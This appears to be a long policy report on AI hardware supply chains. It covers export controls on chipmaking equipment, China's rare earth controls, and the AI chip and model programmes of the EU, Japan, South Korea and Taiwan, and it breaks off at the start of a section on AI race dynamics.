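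Transformative AI could also come from using existing models much more widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful controls on training compute may not prevent China from gaining an industrial advantage. Open-weight models need relatively little compute to run, and Chinese factories that use them produce data that competitors do not have. Developers can use those data to improve the next models for robots and machines, which leads more factories to want the models. A limit of 750 rented processors is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but a manufacturer may need only a few processors in its own factory, which could be Chinese-made.

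## Whether restrictions hold when several economies can supply

American companies design nearly all of the best AI processors, so the US government can restrict sales of them largely by itself. It has less power over chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies sell them too. With six competing economies instead of two, a country that loses access to a rival's machines can look for another seller before having to build its own.

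Suppose China buys a type of machine from four economies in equal shares, and each can raise its sales by a third at short notice. If one stops selling, the other three can make up the loss. If two stop, China still gets two-thirds of its usual supply, and if three stop, it gets one-third. The supply ends only if all four stop. The last seller also has the most to gain from continuing to sell, because its customers have no other supplier.

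Governments do not need such an agreement for every type of machine. A chip factory needs many types of equipment, and withholding one can be enough to limit production if no supplier outside the agreement makes it. The Dutch government alone can stop sales of EUV machines, but most other types have suppliers in at least two economies.

### Exports after the American controls

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published the most direct evidence on how other suppliers respond. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They studied 32 categories of goods, mostly chips and chipmaking equipment, and four rounds of American controls from June 2020 to November 2023. Only the last two rounds, in October 2022 and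 November 2023, covered equipment. They left out the Entity List because they wanted rules that applied to all of China.

Their method is a difference-in-differences with an extra comparison. It sets controlled goods against uncontrolled ones, and exports to China against exports to other places. In simplified form, with growth as the ratio of exports after the controls to exports before them:

Effect = (growth of controlled goods to China ÷ growth of other goods to China) ÷ (growth of controlled goods elsewhere ÷ growth of other goods elsewhere)

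For example, suppose EU sales of controlled machines to China double while sales of other chip-related goods to China grow by 25%, and both grow by 10% elsewhere. The effect is (2 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.1 ÷ 1.1) = 1.6, an increase of 60%. The comparison with other goods removes the effect of a general boom in Chinese demand, and the comparison with other destinations removes that of a worldwide boom in chipmaking machines.

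The table gives their main results. The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| Exporter | Goods | Change in exports to China | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips | −21.6% | −39% to 0% |
| United States | Equipment | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| The six other economies together | Equipment | +66.2% | +38% to +100% |
| European Union | Equipment | +139% | +84% to +211% |
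| Singapore | Equipment | +94% | +31% to +186% |
| Japan | Equipment | +65% | +25% to +118% |
| South Korea | Equipment | +24% | −16% to +84% |
| Taiwan | Equipment | −37.7% | −55% to −15% |
| Taiwan | Chips | −25.8% | −40% to −8% |

The increase in equipment from the six other economies was worth about $11.45 billion a year. American equipment exports did not measurably fall, so the increase cannot have come simply from Dutch and Japanese machines replacing American ones. Chinese chipmakers were buying more in total. In December 2023, China's imports of chipmaking equipment were nearly double those of a year earlier.

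Some of these purchases were probably stockpiling. The effect was small for the first eight months after a control and then grew. It was 28% for the rules of October 2022 and 74.2% for those of November 2023. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had begun to restrict their own exports, and Chinese companies had reason to expect more rules.

Taiwan was the only one of the six whose exports of both chips and equipment fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to the close ties between TSMC and the American chip industry, which make Taiwanese companies more likely to comply with American rules.

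The fall in American chip exports is less certain than the rise in equipment, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. But a calculation limited to months with some exports gives a larger and clearer fall of 36%. Bonnet and colleagues also express the change as an equivalent export tax, which would be about 4.3% if buyers cut their purchases by 5% when the price rises by 1% (21.6 ÷ 5). That is small for a policy meant to hold back a rival, probably because the trade categories combine AI processors with ordinary chips, which American companies may still sell.

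### What the trade figures leave open

The customs codes for equipment are just as broad. They do not separate the most advanced lithography machines from older ones, so the figures cannot show whether China obtained the machines the US government most wanted to withhold. Much of the increase may have been older equipment for making car and appliance chips.

The Chinese government was also subsidising chip factories at the time, which may have needed the same goods that the US had placed under export controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase in equipment exports fell from 66% to about 37%. It remained statistically significant, so this kind of demand explains only part of the increase.

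The data end less than a year after the last round of controls, and for South Korea they end in December 2023. A factory that buys three years' worth of machines in one year will order fewer afterwards, so in such a short period stockpiling could look like lasting replacement. The six economies also sold more equipment to Southeast Asia. Companies there may have sent some of it on to China, but they may also have been building their own factories.

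Chipmakers can make AI processors even with older machines. ASML's immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing a layer in several exposures, though this costs more than using EUV. Immersion machines that reached China before the controls can keep producing AI processors for years. But Huawei's small output suggests that Chinese chipmakers lack more than machines.

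### The Dutch and Japanese controls

American officials had foreseen that other suppliers might fill the gap and asked their allies to restrict the same equipment. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited President Biden in January 2023, and his government announced new licence rules on 8 March. It published them on 30 June, to take effect on 1 September. Dutch News' *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September* (2023) says the rules resulted from negotiations with the United States. Borneo Bulletin's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September* reports that the Dutch government presented them as a matter of its own national security and called them "country neutral".

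The Dutch rules required a licence for immersion machines from the NXT:2000i model onwards, according to an ASML statement in Overclock3D's *ASML responds to new Dutch Semiconductor Export Restrictions*. Sales of EUV machines were already restricted, and the government did not restrict ASML's other machines. It expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, according to Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. In September 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i.

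Japan also introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, in agreement with the US government. This mattered because Japanese companies are strong in several types of equipment that Dutch companies do not make.

The delay between announcement and enforcement probably weakened the policy. Chinese buyers had almost six months between the Dutch announcement in March and the start of the rules in September, and the rules did not cover the 1980i for another year. Advance notice is fair to exporters, but customers can use it to decide which machines to order first.

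### How American law reaches foreign companies

The US government can also act without its allies' consent. The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. It can cover a chip that contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The US used this rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department extended it to advanced processors for China.

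The *de minimis* rule covers foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the product's value. With a 25% threshold, a European machine worth $10 million would need an American licence to go to China if it contained $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2 million. The 2022 controls also barred American citizens and companies from helping to develop certain advanced chips in China without a licence, wherever they did the work.

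These rules have the most force against companies that cannot do without American technology, such as TSMC and ASML. A company that uses less of it has less to fear and may be able to replace the rest. Heavy use of the rules could therefore lead foreign companies to put less American technology in their machines, which would weaken the rules over time. An agreement with the exporter's own government avoids that problem, because ASML needs a Dutch licence whatever parts it uses.

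Bonnet and colleagues read the growth in equipment exports as a sign that the rules had limited effect abroad. But much of that equipment may have been legal to sell under all the governments' rules.

### What the allies gave up

The Dutch and Japanese governments gave up some freedom over what their companies sell, and their companies lost potential customers for particular machines. The financial cost was small at first. ASML expected only a limited effect from the 2023 rules, according to GPS Daily's *Dutch restrictions on chip exports set for September*. The Jordan Times reported that ASML called the 2024 extension a "technical change" and did not expect it to affect its financial outlook. Total EU equipment sales to China grew strongly after the American controls, so the allies restricted their most advanced machines while selling many more of the others.

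Countries that restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China may lose more sales later, because Chinese chipmakers that fear losing foreign equipment have a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers even when the local machine is worse, and those toolmakers then gain experience. The allies also have to trust one another to refuse the same sales. If Japan refuses a licence and a European company sells a similar machine, the Japanese company loses the sale and China still gets its factory.

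### China's rare earth quotas of 2010

China has used its own chokepoint, rare earths, several times. In 2009 its mines produced 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. In September a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands. Japan detained the captain, and China stopped rare earth shipments to Japan for a time. The full-year quota fell from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025).

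Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element, and peaked in 2011. The United States took the case to the World Trade Organization in March 2012, and Japan, the EU and Canada joined it. China lost in 2014 and removed the quotas in 2015.

New supplies of rare earths came slowly. A processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013, six years after the government approved it. Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source, reopened, closed when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work in 2018 with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder. By 2020 the mine supplied about 15% of the world's rare earth oxide, but most of its concentrate went to China for processing.

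Users adapted faster. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how manufacturers around the world responded. They first measured how much a shortage would hurt each industry:

Sensitivity = sum, over all the rare earths an industry needs, of amount needed × difficulty of substitution

An industry's sensitivity depends on the amount of rare earths that it and its suppliers use and on how difficult each element is to replace. Difficulty is scored from 0, for an element with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none. An industry that needs dysprosium for electric motors is therefore more sensitive than one that uses the same amount of rare earths in batteries and could switch to lithium-ion.

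They then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to identify those for using the elements more efficiently or replacing them. After 2010, industries outside China whose sensitivity was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents than otherwise expected. One of the patents came from the South Korean company Daesung Electric, which designed a position sensor without rare earth magnets and gave the recent price increase as its reason.

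The same difference in sensitivity was associated with export growth 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Alfaro and colleagues found no such gains in China, where manufacturers still had plentiful supplies. Chinese companies had also filed more patents after the American controls of 2007.

The export result compares industries within each country, so it does not show that rare earth users as a whole exported more than they would have without the quotas. Demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare earth magnets, was also growing in these years, but a lasting change in demand would not explain why the surge in patents faded after China lifted the quotas in 2015. In the economists' model, other countries suffer considerable losses while technology stays fixed, but almost none once companies have adapted.

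### The controls of 2025 and the Busan truce

The 2010 quotas affected the whole world. In December 2024, by contrast, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony specifically to the United States, soon after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some semiconductors. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to US government figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

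The licence requirement for seven rare earths followed in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. In October China announced much broader rules, covering rare earth products made anywhere in the world and the tools, technical information and help from Chinese nationals needed to make them, according to the Institute for Progress (2025). The rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule, with Chinese minerals in place of American technology.

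Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed on a truce. China promised to buy more American farm goods and suspended the October rules for a year. It also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping make the US government back down in the trade war.

The truce has held, though both governments have added restrictions since. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). In September the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The United States released its rule on rented AI compute three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures.

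The Shenzhen summit settled none of this. Both sides promised to draw up a plan for stable relations but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account of the summit did not mention rare earths or chip controls. Five days later, China extended the pause on its minerals ban by two months. The next day, the United States proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which it said could rise to 40%. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

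| Chinese measure | Status after the Shenzhen summit |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls, including foreign-made products (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of these minerals to US military users | In force |

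A suspension also leaves much of the system in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters of these minerals still need licences. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a republished news analysis, reports that rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated, but it gives no figures.

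China's hold on minerals has therefore given it some protection against American pressure, but it did not prevent the new rule on compute. China may be holding back for political reasons. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AFP that Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress in October 2027 (*China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, The Standard, 2026).

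### How quickly buyers can replace each input

A chokepoint lasts only until buyers find another source or learn to do without the product. The main chokepoints in AI hardware differ greatly in how long that takes.

| Input | Who can cut it off | How far replacement has got |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | China | Users began saving material within a year or two of the 2010 quotas, but China still had over 91% of refining in 2024 |
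| EUV machines | Netherlands, with American influence | No other supplier; development took more than thirty years |
| Advanced immersion machines | Netherlands and Japan, if both take part | Chinese factories bought many machines before the rules tightened |
| Advanced AI processors | United States and Taiwan | Huawei makes weaker substitutes in small numbers |

Rare earths should be the easiest of these to replace, even though China's share of refining has hardly changed. Companies in the United States, France and Japan processed them before Chinese competition drove many out of business, so the methods are well known. The obstacles are money, pollution and the time it takes to build a plant. Investors also know that China can relax its controls and let prices fall, as it did in 2015. A government could remove much of that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price, and new plants might then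 supply essential users within five to ten years.

EUV machines are much harder to replace, because money alone cannot solve the technical problems. A Chinese company would already know that the method works, and could learn from patents, published research and former employees of ASML's suppliers. It would still have to reproduce the work of many specialised companies without their help.

American and Dutch export controls mainly hold back China, which is behind in frontier models. A complete Chinese ban on rare earth exports would affect the economies that build most AI hardware, so it is more likely than those controls to delay the first transformative AI.

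Such a delay might be short, because chipmaking needs only small amounts of rare earths. Suppose a lithography machine that sells for $200 million contains rare earths worth $2,000. If their price rose 45 times, as the price of cerium did after 2010, they would cost $90,000, or less than 0.05% of the machine's price. Its maker could outbid almost any other user and store several years' supply at little cost. A high price would do chipmakers little harm, but a refused licence could stop production of a machine because one small magnet was missing. The danger is therefore greatest in the first months of a ban, for companies that have no stocks and whose suppliers have none.

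## What the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan add to AI development

The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply most of the machines, materials, memory and factories behind AI, but American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models. The four economies could still bring transformative AI nearer by providing better or more plentiful inputs for every developer, training frontier models of their own, or using AI more widely, which brings in revenue for further development.

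### The European Union

Europe's largest contribution comes from ASML, because every foundry that makes advanced AI processors uses its EUV machines. One recent model prints up to 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the model before it, so a factory that switches can print over a third more wafers with the same number of machines.

The EU's largest public programme for AI pays for data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced these "AI gigafactories" in February 2025. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, opened the competition for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. It plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The preliminary terms for bidders are in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026):

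| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

Together the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion, about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's compute. The world adds that much in about nine days at the present rate of growth. The sites would probably open in 2028 with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will be eight times as large after 21 months, and the sites' opening capacity would then be less than 0.2% of the total. Bidders score points for offering more chips, so the sites could have more than these minimums.

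The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, roughly a twentieth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. EU and national budgets would provide up to €10 billion of it. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed. Most of the rest depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. Eighteen of the 27 member governments have promised about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government declined because it had no room in its budget and did not want to reserve so much compute in advance.

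Governments will pay by buying computing time once a site is running, so companies must first raise the money to build it. The Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, but three participants said companies are becoming sceptical of the business model, according to a report relayed by Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts quoted in the report worried mainly about demand, because very few firms want to rent compute to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

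The deadline for bids to build AI gigafactories has moved from 12 November to 4 February 2027 for medium sites, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), and to 30 December for large ones, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get hardware, so the sites will compete with American data centres for the same chips.

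The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to double the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but the share is still below 10%. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) says the act concentrated too much on building factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a revision that would support these neglected areas. According to van Gerven's *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026), the Commission wants €120 billion of public and private investment but has not said how much the EU would pay.

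The Commission also launched a smaller programme in November. It will spend €525 million on European chip designers, which earn less than 1% of their industry's worldwide revenue, and offers grants of €16 million to more advanced start-ups, according to Calea Europeană's *S-a lansat Platforma Europeană pentru Proiectarea Cipurilor*. Such a grant would cover about 3% of what Yeung and colleagues estimate it costs to design one 5-nanometre chip, so the money is better suited to designing simpler chips than to developing a competitor to Nvidia.

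The French company Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of large AI models, and ASML is one of its main shareholders. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* compared a preview of it with leading Chinese open-weight models on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests:

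| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | 1.0 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | 753 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 42 | 320 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | 552 billion |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 38 | 1.05 trillion |

Mistral's Large 4 had the highest score of any model outside the United States and China. The company trained it further before releasing the weights, so the final version may score higher. Mistral now calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but in a blind comparison the company published, graders preferred the coding answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78% of cases.

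Mistral trained its Large 4 model in Europe on Nvidia processors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company markets it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI models. A European hospital or bank that does not want to depend on an American service might adopt AI sooner because of Large 4. The model does little to advance the frontier, since other developers can already download stronger models from China.

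### Japan

Japanese companies also contribute mainly by supplying others. They make wafers and light-sensitive coatings for chip factories, as well as materials for mounting finished chips. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in the circuit boards beneath advanced processors, and Nittobo is the main producer of a glass cloth that keeps those boards from warping in the heat. When AI orders outgrew Nittobo's production in 2025, chip companies competed for the cloth, which shows how a small supplier can slow a much larger industry.

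The Japanese government also wants to manufacture advanced processors at home. In 2022 Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other companies founded Rapidus, a foundry on the northern island of Hokkaido. The most advanced logic chips made in Japan at the time used a process of about 40 nanometres. Rapidus planned to skip several generations and begin mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027. IBM licensed the technology to Rapidus and trained the company's engineers in New York State. Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working 2-nanometre transistors that July.

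Making a working transistor is much easier than running a profitable factory, which has to print billions of them on each chip with few defects. Rapidus hopes to learn faster by processing wafers one at a time. Many factories process wafers in batches at some steps, which is cheap but means engineers wait longer for results and cannot try a different setting on each wafer. However, single-wafer machines can be slower in large-scale production.

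Goldberg and colleagues' estimate of learning allows a rough calculation of Rapidus's cost disadvantage. Suppose Rapidus and TSMC had started 2-nanometre production together and Rapidus made a quarter as many wafers. Each wafer made by one firm gives the other 0.14 wafers' worth of experience. For every 100 wafers TSMC made, Rapidus would therefore have the experience of 39 wafers (25 + 0.14 × 100), and TSMC would have the experience of 103.5 (100 + 0.14 × 25). Rapidus's unit cost would be about 43% higher than TSMC's. The real gap should be larger, because TSMC began 2-nanometre production in late 2025 and has made every earlier generation.

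Public money will have to cover much of that gap at first. In November 2025 the Japanese government planned to bring its total support for Rapidus to about ¥2.9 trillion (then roughly $19 billion) by the 2027 financial year. In February 2026 Rapidus raised about ¥270 billion more from the government and over 30 companies. In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC spent twice the government's planned total for Rapidus. Rapidus estimated it would need more than ¥7 trillion by the early 2030s, so it also has to win customers and private lenders.

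Japan's own AI models have received less funding. In October 2025 the telecoms company NTT released tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a single processor and handle Japanese business documents well. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported that the government planned to give a new company about ¥1 trillion over five years. Under the plan, SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks would help build a model with a trillion parameters. A model of that size might not be a frontier model, since Mistral's Large 4 scored lower than a Chinese model with a third as many parameters.

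Wider use of AI may be a better goal for Japan, which has many makers of industrial robots and too few workers. Use also has more room to grow there. In a Japanese government survey for the 2024 financial year, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Models that work well in Japanese could help close that gap even if they aren't the best in the world.

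### South Korea

South Korean memory makers affect the speed of AI more directly. A processor has to read the parameters it needs from memory to produce each piece of an answer. If a model uses 50 billion parameters at each step, stored at one byte each, the processor reads 50 gigabytes per step. Memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second takes about 6 milliseconds to do this, which allows at most 160 steps a second. Doubling the memory's speed raises that limit to 320. Data centres serve many users in the same step, so total output is higher, but slow memory still leaves expensive processors waiting.

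HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as the previous generation. Its three makers built it differently. SK hynix used a proven type of memory chip and had TSMC make the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack that manages the connections. Samsung took more risk with a newer memory process and made the base die in its own foundry. Micron made both parts itself.

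Samsung had good reason to take the risk, because it had struggled to get its previous generation of memory approved by Nvidia, and SK hynix took most of the orders. Samsung's recovery in 2026 gave Nvidia another large source of the fastest memory. Such competition speeds up AI for every developer that buys the processors, wherever it is based.

Competition among three suppliers has not prevented a shortage. Micron has said HBM needs about three times the wafer area of ordinary working memory to store the same amount of data. When manufacturers move production to HBM, they therefore make much less memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers, and its price rises. In December 2025, Micron decided to stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

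World chip revenue will grow 90% in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, according to industry forecasts cited by European Parliament Research. Demand for AI infrastructure and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is among the main causes. Factories cannot expand that fast. If the industry sold 20% more chips, the average price would have to rise 58% to reach that revenue, though some of the rise would come from customers buying more expensive kinds of chip.

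High prices pay for new factories, which take two years or more to build and equip. SK hynix and Samsung are expanding in South Korea, and Micron planned to start production at a new plant in Idaho in 2027. Memory makers lost a great deal of money in 2023 after a similar boom, so each has reason to avoid building too much. But a company that holds back could lose customers to the other two, which makes a lasting shortage less likely than with one supplier.

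The South Korean government also wants national foundation models, large general models that domestic companies can adapt. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI, and offered them processors and data. The programme had a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). The teams' models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, and the government planned to drop the weakest teams over several rounds until two were left.

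The first round showed how hard it is to define a national model. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen with its trained parameters, but the government required teams to train their own from scratch. That rule builds skills and independence, but it also makes teams use compute to train components they could have downloaded.

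A model that reaches 95% of existing performance does not advance the frontier, but it may be good enough for public offices and for factories that cannot send their data abroad. South Koreans already use foreign AI heavily. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other country except the United States, and their fees help fund American models.

South Korea also plans to build up its own compute. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors over several years to its government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If most are Blackwell chips, each equal to a little over two H100s, they would add up to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, as much as all seven European gigafactories after expansion. Companies will use many of them to run factories and train robots.

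### Taiwan

Taiwan has more influence on the supply of AI processors than any other economy. AI orders have filled TSMC's most advanced production lines, and the company's third-quarter profit rose by 68.7%. Customers would evidently buy more chips if TSMC could make them, so its decisions about expansion affect every leading AI laboratory.

TSMC has to be cautious about expanding, because it cannot easily use a new factory for anything else if AI demand falls. It would lose more by being cautious if it had a strong competitor, since customers could take their orders there. Samsung is the closest to being one, and won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla in 2025. But Samsung's foundry business is far smaller than TSMC's, so TSMC faces much less pressure to expand than the memory makers do.

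Most of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, though foreign governments have persuaded it to build elsewhere:

| Location | Process | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre | In production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometre | Production in 2027 |
| Arizona, third factory | 2-nanometre and A16, the generation after it | Production by about 2030 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first factory | 12- to 28-nanometre | In production since late 2024 |
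| Kumamoto, second factory | 3-nanometre, after a change of plan in February 2026 | Under construction |
| Dresden, Germany | 12- to 28-nanometre | Production in 2027 |

TSMC's factory in Dresden and its first in Kumamoto mostly serve makers of cars and industrial equipment, so they add little to AI. Its Arizona factory matters more because it makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the first of which Nvidia showed in October 2025. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, the factory there does not supply finished AI processors on its own.

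Taiwan's government limits what TSMC can make abroad. Under the current "N-2" rule, which officials explained in late 2025, TSMC's factories abroad must be at least two generations behind its newest production in Taiwan. An earlier version required only one. With 2-nanometre chips as the newest, 4-nanometre production abroad would comply, but the 3-nanometre factory in Arizona, which is one generation behind, would not comply until another generation entered production in Taiwan. A16 might count as that generation, depending on how officials classify it.

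The rule keeps TSMC's best engineers and newest machines close together, which probably helps it solve production problems faster. It also preserves Taiwan's importance to its allies. The drawback for AI is that foreign factories cannot make the newest processors, even if Taiwan runs short of land, electricity or engineers. TSMC already uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and the island closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025.

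The United States has pushed in the other direction. Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, it promised to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, including $100 billion that TSMC had already announced, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. A month later the Supreme Court struck down the type of tariff used to set the 20% rate, but the US government can still impose tariffs on chips under a different law.

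The agreement also lets a Taiwanese company that is building an American factory import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned output without paying future chip tariffs. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the factory is finished. This gives TSMC a reason to build large factories in America, though not necessarily to build more in total. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

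Taiwan may soon tighten its export rules as well. In October its economy minister said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports, according to The Insider's *ЕС выделит €525 млн стартапам-разработчикам чипов*. Taiwan has put much less effort into its own AI models. Its public project, TAIDE, adapted Meta's open-weight models to the Chinese used in Taiwan, which helps public offices and schools but is not meant to compete with the most advanced models.

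### More compute or duplicated effort

Competition among suppliers may make compute cheaper and more plentiful for the leading laboratories. Alternatively, national programmes may be using scarce chips to reproduce what American and Chinese models could already do.

Competition among suppliers helps most where supply is tightest, because every finished processor needs its own chips, memory and packaging:

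Finished processors = the smallest of three numbers: how many the available processor chips, memory stacks and packaging capacity would each allow

Suppose there are enough chips for 10 million processors, enough memory for 8 million and enough packaging for 9 million. The industry can finish only 8 million processors. If memory makers raise their output by a quarter, the total rises to 9 million, and packaging becomes the limit. Another million chips from a new foundry would not raise the total in either case. Competition among memory makers therefore speeds up AI only as long as TSMC and the packaging plants keep pace.

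Competition in memory has a weaker effect on the price of processors. Suppose a processor sells for $35,000 and contains $3,000 worth of memory. If competition cuts the price of the memory by 20%, the saving is $600, less than 2% of the processor's price, and Nvidia may keep it as profit. Laboratories gain more from additional processors and from faster memory that lets each one do more work.

National programmes take chips that American laboratories could otherwise buy, but not enough to matter much. The European gigafactories and the South Korean order come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the world's present total. Even if all these chips went to waste, about 18 days of growth at the present rate would replace them. They will also arrive over several years, and by then the total will be much larger. The rules for the gigafactories allow large foreign cloud companies to rent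 part of the capacity, so some of it could serve American developers.

| Programme | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| ASML's faster EUV machines | More compute for everyone |
| HBM competition between SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | More compute, as new factories open |
| TSMC's expansion in Taiwan | More compute |
| TSMC's factories abroad | More compute if Taiwan lacks room to expand, otherwise duplication |
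| Rapidus | Duplication at first, more compute if it reaches large-scale production |
| AI gigafactories | Mostly duplication, with some gain in wider use |
| National models in South Korea and Japan | Duplication at the frontier, with some gain in wider use |
| Mistral | Duplication at the frontier, though open weights help other developers and users |

The programmes that contribute most to AI development are mainly commercial, run by companies that sell worldwide. Programmes that duplicate existing models depend more on public support and have aims other than speeding up AI. A government may reasonably pay for a weaker model if it fears that a foreign company or government could cut off its access to a better one. The weaker model would give it some protection but would probably not make the first transformative AI arrive any sooner.

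Rapidus's effect is the hardest to judge. If it produces only a few expensive wafers, it will have used EUV machines and engineers that TSMC could have used better. If it succeeds, Nvidia and other designers will have another supplier of advanced chips, and TSMC will have more reason to expand. The supply of compute could then grow by more than Rapidus's own output, though probably not before the end of the decade.

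## Whether close competition makes developers hurry

More chips help every developer that can buy them. A developer can also save time by doing less safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or keeping it off the internet during training. Each developer may prefer to be careful but fear that a less careful rival will finish first. If they all cut safety work for this reason, rivalry speeds up AI and also makes it more dangerous.

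### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into mathematics. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ, and the team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

Score = c − s

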